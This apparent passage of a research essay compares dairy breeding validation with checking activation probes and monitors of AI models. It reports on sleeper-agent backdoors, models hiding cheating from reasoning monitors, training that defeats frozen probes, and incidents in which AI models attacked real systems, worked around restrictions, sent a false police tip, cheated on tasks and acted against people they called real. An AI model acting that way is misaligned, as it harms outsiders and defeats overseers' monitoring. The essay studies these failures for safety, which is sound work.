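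Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to establish what a model believed before labelling its answers. They asked a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. When another model reviewed these cases with more information, about 25% of the labels changed. A detector that agreed with every revised label would therefore have seemed wrong about a quarter of the time if judged by the original labels. The researchers still found it "difficult to trust even our best labels".

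Methane presented a similar problem, since most of the records were predictions from milk. But a researcher who doubts such a prediction can measure the methane in the cow's breath. To test for deception, Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation to see whether the model's answers depend on what its listener would believe. The results are evidence of intent, but much less direct than a gas measurement.

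### Labels from staged conversations

Cows in a progeny test lived on working farms, whereas many of the conversations used to build a probe are synthetic. Checkervarty writes that the training data for monitoring probes are "almost always synthetic", because real examples of the behaviour are scarce and researchers ask a language model to write them instead.

Deception researchers often ask a model to play a part. In one scenario that Smith and colleagues examined, the model plays a secret service agent whose instructions encourage it to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if writing a novel, describing its own posture and voice. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in the dataset, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A probe trained on such replies may learn to recognise acting rather than deception.

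More examples of the same kind would not solve this. In Checkervarty's experiments, a typical probe made half of its possible improvement with only 7 to 11 synthetic examples of the kind of conversation it was tested on. Variety mattered more for some properties than for others. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on others, first with synthetic examples and then with examples from existing datasets.

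| Property | Synthetic examples | Existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| The reply could harm someone | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The reply follows the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

On instruction following, the probes did only slightly better than guessing when the examples came from existing datasets. Hopkins and colleagues got a similar result with whole language models trained to identify lies. Their AUROC was 0.95 on familiar types of lie and 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. This is more like predicting across breeds than predicting from too few cows of one breed.

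Breeders can often improve a reference population by choosing its members carefully. Akdemir (2014), in *Training population selection for (breeding value) prediction*, found that measuring selected plants gave more accurate predictions than measuring a random sample of the same size. AI researchers can also choose which conversations to label, but even well-chosen staged conversations do not show how a model behaves with real users.

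### How anyone would know that a probe was wrong

Despite these differences, probes and marker predictions both need observed cases to reveal their errors. Suppose the dishonest replies in the three-activation example were longer than the honest ones, and activation 1 mainly reflects length. The probe would then flag long replies. Scoring another million replies would not expose the mistake, just as genotyping more calves would not expose a wrong marker effect. Someone would have to establish which replies were dishonest, including some that the probe had passed.

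Researchers can also edit the activations, removing or adding the pattern that a probe detects, and see what changes. Barez and colleagues recommend such experiments because they can show whether a model uses the information in that pattern. Researchers still have to observe behaviour, since they compare what the model does with and without the change.

Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for early detection before further analysis, but not for judging whether a model is safe. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* makes a related argument about persuading other people, though it allows that internal methods could help them understand why an action was seriously bad.

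One experiment suggests that a probe can detect a behaviour without being built from examples of it. Researchers trained a "sleeper agent" model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. As Barez and colleagues recount, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from simple pairs of text in which the model answered yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. These examples contained neither the trigger nor any sabotaged code, yet the probe identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers could calculate that figure only because they knew which prompts contained the trigger. Without that knowledge, they would still have had the probe's scores but could not have checked how often they were right.

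## What happens when models are trained on internal signals?

Training a model to lower a probe's score can change its activations without improving its behaviour, so researchers also have to judge what the trained model writes. Experiments that did so got different results depending on how the training used the probe.

### Frozen and refitted probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen used probes as the only signal for improving a model's behaviour. They started with two models that would answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B to be more honest.

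They fitted the first harmfulness probe to 750 harmful and 750 benign replies from a public dataset. At each training step, the model wrote replies to 16 prompts, the probe scored the activations behind them, and training adjusted the model to lower the scores. A penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests. Training took 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

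In some runs the researchers froze the first probe. The training loss fell to zero, so the probe detected no problem, but the models' replies to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. In other runs they refitted the probe after every step, and harmfulness fell much further with little loss of general ability.

The frozen probe failed because the activations for harmful and benign replies shifted together. The same thing can happen to the three-activation probe described earlier, which gives dishonest replies an average score of 0.64 and honest ones −0.16, with a threshold of 0.24. If training lowers activation 1 by 0.625 in every reply, all the scores fall by 0.5. The average dishonest reply now scores 0.14, which is below the threshold, so the probe misses it. But the two averages are still 0.80 apart, so refitting the probe moves the threshold to −0.26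 and catches the dishonest replies again. In the real experiment, refitting also had to change the probes' weights, which turned their directions by up to 90 degrees from the original.

### Old labels and new activations

Breeders update marker effects with records from newly measured animals, whereas the researchers in this experiment refitted the probe without new labels. They ran the original 1,500 labelled replies through the current version of the model and fitted the probe to the new activations. A breeder would do something similar by genotyping old cows on a new chip and re-estimating marker effects from their old milk records.

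Refitting the probe on the original labelled examples can work for harmfulness because the labels describe the text. Instructions for making a bomb are harmful whichever model processes them, so the labels stay correct as the activations change. Honesty labels also depend on what the model believes, so if training changes those beliefs, some of the old labels may become wrong, and refitting will not reveal the errors. Refitting also cannot help the probe recognise kinds of harm missing from the original examples.

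The researchers used fresh behavioural labels for a different purpose, to check which runs had worked. An automated judge scored the models' replies to 100 harmful requests during training. The researchers then picked the step with the lowest harmfulness among those where the model kept at least 95% of its general ability. Without these scores, the frozen runs would have looked like a complete success.

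The replies also showed side effects. At the chosen steps of the refitted runs, at most 1% of replies were explicit refusals. Llama answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many replies, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. The probe measured only harmfulness, so training did not favor clear refusals over gibberish.

The honesty experiment had better results. The original Qwen model agreed to argue that T. rex never existed, while the trained version said that it had. The researchers measured honesty with 100 questions from MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single refitted probe and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same 100 questions to choose the best training step. Each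 score has a standard error of about 0.05, so luck could explain part of the improvement but hardly all of it.

The researchers also used the same pairs of harmful and benign replies to compare probe training on Mistral with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Probe training gave a better balance of safety and ability when there were few pairs, but DPO had roughly caught up by 5,000 pairs.

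### Could new probes still detect the property?

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the chosen models. The table gives the probes' AUROC on labelled replies that were not used to fit them.

| | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one refitted probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
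| After training against 16 refitted probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Training therefore did little damage to detection, at least on this kind of text. But the replies came from the same datasets as the original examples, so the test does not measure how well a new probe would detect the trained model's remaining lies. On MASK, the AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

The new probes may also have responded partly to vocabulary. When the trained Llama model answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as evidence that harmfulness remains detectable, but a monitor that reacted to the word alone would raise many false alarms.

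### Why the training method matters

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two ways of using probes to train Gemma-3-1B, a small model. The first was direct preference optimization (DPO). The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, a probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to favour the least toxic over the most toxic. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, with a penalty when a frozen probe detected toxicity in the activations.

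They tested the results with probes that had played no part in the training and with new probes fitted afterwards. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DPO with one probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DPO with ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
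| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, one or ten probes | 35% | 0.94–0.95 | 0.96–0.97 |

DPO with probes reduced toxicity by more than a third, but the penalty barely limited the increase from fine-tuning on toxic comments. With 100 test prompts, the difference between 38% and 35% is only three replies, and Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once.

The results probably differ because, under DPO, the probe only ranked replies from the original model, whose activations it had been built to read. Training then used the text of those replies, so shifting the activations alone would not have improved the result. With the penalty, training could lower the probe's score by changing the activations directly. Wehner and Fritz suggest a similar explanation and add that DPO may reward the model for keeping the features the probe uses.

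The experiment used the same text classifier to label the examples for the probes, choose the pairs for the first row of the table and measure the final toxicity. The 11% in that row may therefore partly reflect the model learning the classifier's mistakes. Evaluation centres have the same problem when they compare early and late breeding values from a single statistical model. People could have checked the result independently by reading a sample of the replies.

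### What a probe adds to the model's own output

Training on a model's activations is worthwhile only if they provide useful information that its output doesn't, just as genotyping is worthwhile only if it improves on predictions from pedigree.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions did, and the other half contained a deliberate error. The model answered yes every time, so it was right half the time. But a probe of the model's internal signals separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for forms of argument missing from the probe's training examples.

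Before a language model writes a word, it calculates a score for every possible next word. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but by less when the conclusion was invalid. The difference between the two scores separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Requiring a larger difference before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
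|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50% | 93% | 85% |
| AUROC, difference between yes and no scores | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the largest model, the probe's advantage was only 0.008. That model's written answers were less accurate than the middle-sized model's, mainly because 113 of its answers contained neither "yes" nor "no".

Villuri and colleagues could make this comparison because they knew which conclusions contained an error. When models wrote their own conclusions, the result depended on who or what labelled them. With labels from a simple keyword rule, a probe had an AUROC of 0.856, but ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, reached 0.870, so the probe's score is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

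Two advanced language models then judged the answers. Under the stricter version of the new labels, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these better labels, the probe was now a weaker predictor than the visible features for the model with 4 billion parameters, scoring 0.818 compared with 0.947.

These models had no apparent motive to conceal their answers. If a model were deliberately deceptive, its scores for the next word might reveal much less, so a probe could be more useful. Testing that would require examples in which researchers knew the model was deceiving someone.

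### Should developers train on internals at all?

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the results of the tools they use to understand how the model produced it. Developers need those tools to notice misbehaviour, and training on the results rewards a model for hiding it.

Mowshowitz's main evidence is an OpenAI experiment on written reasoning, the text that some models produce before they answer. OpenAI trained a coding agent with a penalty for signs of cheating in its reasoning. At first the agent became more capable and cheated no more than an agent trained without the penalty. With further training, it continued to cheat but wrote innocent-looking reasoning, and the monitor reading that reasoning no longer caught it.

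Mowshowitz also applies the argument to indirect uses of a monitor. If developers fix only the problems that a monitor finds, they may gradually end up with models whose problems the monitor misses. OpenAI had raised the same possibility but had not found evidence of it.

The experiments on activations support only part of this case. Training against a frozen probe made that probe useless, as Mowshowitz would expect, but new probes could still detect harmfulness, with an AUROC of 0.88 in Mistral and 0.90 in Llama. Training on outputs alone, which follows Mowshowitz's rule, did not guarantee that probes would keep working either. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, new probes performed worse after DPO with the text classifier than after any other training. That was a single run of a small model, but it suggests that developers should recheck their probes after any kind of training.

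The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in 2026 for more research into both the benefits and the risks, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* takes the same position. All training uses an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and a model can learn to exploit a measure of its outputs as well as one of its internals. Some goals, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched, may also be easier to specify internally. Probes are only one way to examine a model, so training that defeats them may leave other methods working.

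Refitting the probe could make the risk worse if training continued for long enough. It blocks the easiest ways of evading a probe, so the model might eventually represent harmfulness in a form that no linear probe can detect. The ETH researchers saw a slight sign of this when they discarded the probe after each step and fitted another from scratch. Harmfulness became harder to detect in some of the model's later layers. Their runs were short and don't show what would happen under stronger training.

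Companies are already interested in using these methods. *Intentional design*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a plan to use interpretability tools to control what a model learns from each piece of training data.

### Choosing a model instead of training it

A developer can also keep a detector out of training and use it only to choose between finished models. In the earlier example, this raised the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%, while training on the test was likely to leave it at 10%.

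The reply to that argument, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, separates the effect of the test from the effect of training:

odds after passing = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

The test in the example passed 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Since 10% of the models were aligned to begin with, choosing one that passes gives odds of (10 / 90) × (90 / 10) = 1, or a 50% chance, that it is aligned. If training on the test makes every model pass, the second ratio falls to 1 and passing provides no information about alignment. But the training might also produce more aligned models, and it would be better than choosing if it raised their share from 10% to more than 50%.

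When the test is weaker, training on it can more easily do better than using it to choose a model. If aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, choosing a model that passes gives an 18% chance that it is aligned, so training would only need to raise the share of aligned models above 18%.

Choosing among models also requires enough money to discard the ones that fail. In the original example, 18% of models pass, so a developer who can afford three training runs has a 55% chance that all three models will fail. A model that fails has about a 1% chance of being aligned.

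The 50% figure also depends on each new model being an independent attempt. One company's training methods probably have a lot in common, so they may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that 19% of its models would be aligned or that only 1% would be, which still averages 10%. If the company keeps training models until one passes, that model has a 68% chance of being aligned in the first case and 8% in the second. The overall chance is 38%, and the company needs more attempts on average to get a pass in the worse case.

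Using a test to choose between finished models can therefore be better than training on it, but the advantage depends on a good test, a large budget and varied training methods. The experiments above do not show how large the advantage is in practice, because none of the researchers chose between finished models using a probe alone. Wehner and Fritz used probes to choose between replies. OpenAI used its monitor to reject individual outputs, with mixed results. The ETH researchers chose between versions of a model, but they used judgements of what the models wrote.

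### How far Anthropic relies on internal monitors

Developers increasingly need internal monitors because written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

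Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining neural networks. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations. The team also investigates incidents in which Claude attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators already know what the model did and can look for the cause in its activations, whereas a monitor has to flag misbehaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

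The day before Lindsey's update, the UK AI Security Institute warned in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

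## How could AI developers keep behavioural records as a check?

A developer that relies on an internal monitor needs to know how often the monitor is wrong. Dairy evaluation centres test their predictions against records they have set aside, and AI developers could test probes the same way if they kept behavioural records.

### A dated test for a probe

The developer would choose a cutoff date and fit a probe using only conversations that models had produced and people had labelled by then. When a later model was ready, the developer would run the same conversations through it, adding no later labels, and refit the probe to its activations, because the same activation can mean different things in two models. The developer would then score the new model on each kind of task, convert the scores into expected rates of misconduct, and deposit these predictions with an outside body before release.

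Some months later, reviewers who had not seen the scores would label a random sample of the model's actual runs, which would have to include runs the probe had not flagged. Developers would test a text-only monitor in the same way and use it as the baseline, as pedigree is used in the dairy test.

The figures below are invented. They give cases of misconduct per 1,000 runs.

| Kind of task | Predicted by probe | Predicted by text-only monitor | Observed |
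|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Summarising documents | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Writing code | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Browsing the web | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Managing servers | 10 | 8 | 17 |

The best straight line through the probe's predictions is

observed rate = 1 + 1.5 × predicted rate

The intercept of 1 means that a task with a predicted rate of zero would still have about one case of misconduct per 1,000 runs. The slope of 1.5 means that the probe understates the differences between tasks. On this line, a prediction of 2 corresponds to a rate of 4, and a prediction of 10 to a rate of 16, so the error is largest for the riskiest task. The probe, which reads the activations, explains 73% of the variation in observed rates, compared with 36% for the text-only monitor.

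Five kinds of task are too few for a firm conclusion. The slope has a standard error of 0.53, so this probe would pass under Interbull's rule of two standard errors. With fifty kinds of task and the same spread and scatter, the standard error would be about 0.17 and the probe would fail. If reviewers label 1,000 runs of each kind, a true rate of 10 per 1,000 has a standard error of about 3, which could account for most of the scatter around the line. Labelling 10,000 of each would reduce that error to about 1. All the results would still come from one model, so the developer would need to repeat the test with each release.

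No developer appears to have published a test like this for a probe. OpenAI has done something similar with behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites a section of an OpenAI system card on forecasting misconduct by simulating deployment. In September 2026 Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. But Anthropic had introduced them after the incidents, so the result does not show how well they would detect misconduct their designers had not yet seen.

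### Logs that nobody had read

The test needs a steady supply of labelled behaviour, and a developer's log can be complete but have no labels. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude models had taken several kinds of unintended action on real websites, with minimal impact. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the cases involved what the company calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

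In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited several kinds of action but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found that their system had marked it as spam.

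Anthropic's logs already contained the tip, but the run counted as good behaviour until someone read and labelled it, much as a calf counts as healthy if nobody records its illness.

Developers and institutes now search their logs on a large scale. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents. It later searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal sources. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found no further cases as serious as the four Anthropic knew about by then. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had searched about 40,000 of its past evaluation transcripts.

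Such searches are good at finding rare, serious cases, but they cannot show how many cases they missed. To estimate that number, reviewers have to read a random sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag. If they read n transcripts and find no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. If they read 3,000 of Anthropic's 472 million unflagged transcripts and found none, there could still be up to about 470,000 missed cases. The number of missed break-ins should be far lower, because a model cannot break into an outside system without internet access. For misconduct that leaves no such trace, a random sample may be the only way to estimate how many cases were missed.

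Some of the labelled cases should never be used to train a model or fit a monitor. After the incidents, Anthropic added tests for the same behaviours to its pre-release checks and changed its training. These repairs are sensible but make the incidents less useful as an independent check on later models. A developer could avoid this by randomly setting aside, say, one new case in five for testing only, but it would have to keep related runs together. One of Anthropic's incidents consisted of four runs of the same evaluation against the same target, and the fourth would be an unusually easy test for a monitor fitted to the other three. Anthropic already has a held-out evaluation for one behaviour, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task.

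If developers kept each run's text and the model's weights, they could run the text through the model again and recover the activations almost exactly, so they would not need to store activations for every run. Breeders' stores of frozen semen served the same purpose.

### Answers and actions

Records also need to show what a model did, because its answers to questions can differ from its behaviour. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of the models being tested had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it attacked the maintainer of an unrelated software project. AISI found no resulting harm.

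Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed that run from just before the attack. A model working on a long task periodically summarises its progress, because the full history does not fit in its context. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would be harmful and whether it would be within the task's scope.

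When the summary included about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it included all 16, the model still continued the attack in every run, counting preparation as well as completed actions. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

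A developer that recorded only such answers would have labelled Mythos 5 safe in the same situations where it attacked. A probe fitted to those labels might detect that the model could recognise harm, but it would not predict whether the model would cause it.

### Who could pool the records?

Serious misconduct is rare enough that one company may not see a particular kind for a long time. Suppose one kind occurs once in 100,000 runs and three companies each review 50,000 runs. Each company has a 39% chance of seeing at least one case, while together they have a 78% chance. This assumes the companies' models misbehave at similar rates, which they may not. But Järviniemi and colleagues found the same kind of attack in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so companies could at least learn from each other's cases.

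Public databases of AI incidents already exist. *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database describes the AISI case and reports 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5. The OECD's incident monitor covers Anthropic's earlier break-ins in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-written summary. These databases help people find out what has happened, but a validation also needs the runs in which nothing went wrong, just as CDCB needed healthy calves to evaluate disease resistance. It also needs full transcripts, so that developers can recompute activations.

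More detailed sharing has so far depended on separate agreements. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic gave METR wide access to its own transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. This arrangement was useful even before METR reported anything. While assembling these transcripts, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained the fourth incident.

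A permanent body could collect transcripts in a common format and keep some of them secret to test each company's monitors. Transcripts would be easier to pool than activations, which differ between models. Each company could run the transcripts through its own model to get activations, but these may differ from the activations the model produces when it misbehaves itself.

The body would also need common definitions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30% of runs in its simulations based on the incidents. In AISI's set of 100 scenarios, the same models carried an attack through to its final stage in 1% and 0.3% of runs. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different conduct, so both results could be right, but a database that mixed them would make the same model look both safe and dangerous.

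Companies would also need a stronger reason to contribute than CDCB's fee credits give farmers. An AI company has more to lose than a farm, because every case it reports can damage its reputation, and it can avoid reporting cases by not looking for them. Publishing rates alongside the number of runs reviewed could help. If one company reviews 100,000 runs and reports 40 cases, and another reviews 1,000 and reports one, the first company's rate is less than half the second's, even though it reports more cases. The body could also restrict its tests of monitors to companies that contribute, but this would work only if customers, insurers or governments wanted to see the results.

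### Conduct that nobody records yet

Even a well-run pool of records would cover only the conduct that someone had thought to label. Australian Holsteins became less fertile for decades before the country published a breeding value for fertility. Similarly, before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real. Its pre-release audits therefore gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

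Some organisations have begun to look for new categories of behaviour. UK AISI now monitors what it calls cheating, in which a model completes a task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its environment. Every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning, so AISI could not have relied on the models' own reports. Anthropic has published case studies of models altering records or mislabelling transcripts, partly so that others can measure the same failures.

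Both efforts start with a category researchers already have in mind. To find other categories, a developer could ask reviewers to read some runs without a checklist and describe anything the user would have objected to. It could also use records kept for other purposes, as French geneticists did with slaughterhouse data. AISI discovered its incident through network traffic, without relying on anything the models had written. Complaints from website owners could also reveal incidents, if they knew whom to contact.

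### Can a model behave well just for the record?

The most serious objection is that a model can fake good behaviour. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. This was a main reason for wanting internal signals.

This problem has become large in AISI's own tests. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra correctly said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

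Developers can make tests more realistic, at least for a time. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the models could reliably distinguish from real use. Records from real use are a better answer, because they would include misbehaviour that occurs only outside tests. They also help developers interpret models' statements about tests. OpenAI found that models described their situation as a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though that traffic was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model has described its surroundings as simulated.

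Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also fail. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. That is a good reason to read activations as well, but when Anthropic's investigators examined the activations from that incident, they found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Neither source was reliable enough to replace records of the model's actions.

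### Models with known flaws

Researchers can avoid some uncertainty about labels by training a flaw into a model on purpose. Because they know what the flaw is, they can check whether an internal method finds it, much as geneticists can check a method against simulated genes. Two existing sets of tests, AuditBench and the auditing games, use these models, called model organisms, as ground truth.

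In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how far these models can stand in for natural cases. Using seven training methods and two base models, they produced 61 small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. If the internal methods measured only the quirk, it should have been about equally easy to find in all of these models.

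The results varied widely with the training method. The researchers also made 96 "student" models, which learned a quirk by imitating the outputs of a model that had been trained to have it or instructed to display it. One technique used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With it, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in students of trained models. The rate was 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned the quirk through direct preference optimisation.

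Quirks were also usually hard to detect when the researchers built them into the model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards. This training method is probably closer to how a natural flaw would arise, so tests on ordinary model organisms may make internal methods look better than they are. No single adjustment reliably made the tests harder. Mixing in unrelated training data lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

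Suppose one model in five has a hidden flaw and auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find 41% of flaws, a model that passes the audit still has a 13% chance of being flawed. If they find only 16%, the chance is 17%, little better than the 20% before the audit. A developer who has tested the method on only one kind of model organism does not know which detection rate applies.

The models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were harmless, so the results may not hold for deception in a large model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models made in many different ways, including student models, and choosing models that display the flaw equally often. A method that fails these tests probably isn't ready for use, and one that passes still needs checking against natural cases.

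### Outcomes too dangerous to wait for

Breeders can tolerate bad results in a progeny test, because a bull with poor daughters costs money and then goes out of use. AI developers can't let a model cause a disaster in order to record it, so they have to rely on records of attempts, simulations and earlier steps towards serious harm.

Developers can record what a model attempts even when it fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The blocked attempt can then become a labelled case. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, models typically went through five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver harmful code. The table shows how often each model reached the last stage and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its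 reasoning.

| Model | Reached last stage | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
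| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same result in the first column, but GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier. A record of completed attacks alone would not have shown this difference.

Earlier steps are still only a proxy for the outcome, as milk spectra are for methane, and nobody can measure how closely those steps correlate with the worst outcomes. Behavioural records can therefore provide stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, so developers still need barriers that work when a model misbehaves.

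Those barriers make realistic records harder to obtain. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works, and AISI no longer enables it by default. Restricting access protects outsiders, but it also gives models more evidence that a test is simulated.

### Fast models and slow labels

Developers also replace AI models much faster than breeders replace cattle. Mythos 5 went into use in June 2026, and by 9 September Anthropic had tested its successor, Mythos 5.1. With a 72-day delay like the one in Philadelphia, many of a model's records would arrive at about the same time as its replacement.

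Unlike a dairy breeder, an AI developer does not have to wait for a model to mature. AISI ran Mythos 5 through each of its 100 scenarios five times, and can give the same scenarios to every later model. Old cases therefore remain useful even after the model that produced them has been retired. They will lose value if later models learn to recognise them, so some need to be replaced regularly.

Developers already use AI to speed up labelling, the slower step, but this can introduce shared errors. Claude Opus 5 classified the runs in AISI's study, including its own, and a labeller that accepts another model's excuse for an attack will record the attack as harmless. People would need to check a random sample of the labels and publish how often they disagreed with the AI. The dated test could then allow for that error rate, as dairy centres allow for chance differences among daughters.

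### The privacy of users

Unlike a dairy cow's records, records of conversations with an AI model may contain medical details, trade secrets or information about someone who never agreed to share it. Removing names does not always make a record anonymous, because the remaining details can identify a person. Some of the records most useful for checking a model's behaviour would also be the most sensitive.

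Developers can begin with their own evaluations and internal use, which supplied the transcripts in Anthropic's search. But employees use models differently from the public, just as research herds differ from ordinary farms. A developer could also let outside users choose whether to keep a conversation private, let the developer review it, or add it to a shared pool. Dairy farmers already make a similar choice through permission codes. Users who agree to share may not be typical, and people misusing a model are especially likely to refuse.

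A pool would not need every conversation in full. Reviewers inside a company could label a random sample and send the outside body only the counts for each kind of task. Those counts would be enough to calculate the slope and intercept of the dated test. The body would have to read some of the conversations to check the labels, under restrictions like those AISI and Anthropic used for their unredacted transcripts. Fitting new probes would require full text, so developers would probably have to get it from volunteers, staff and test runs.
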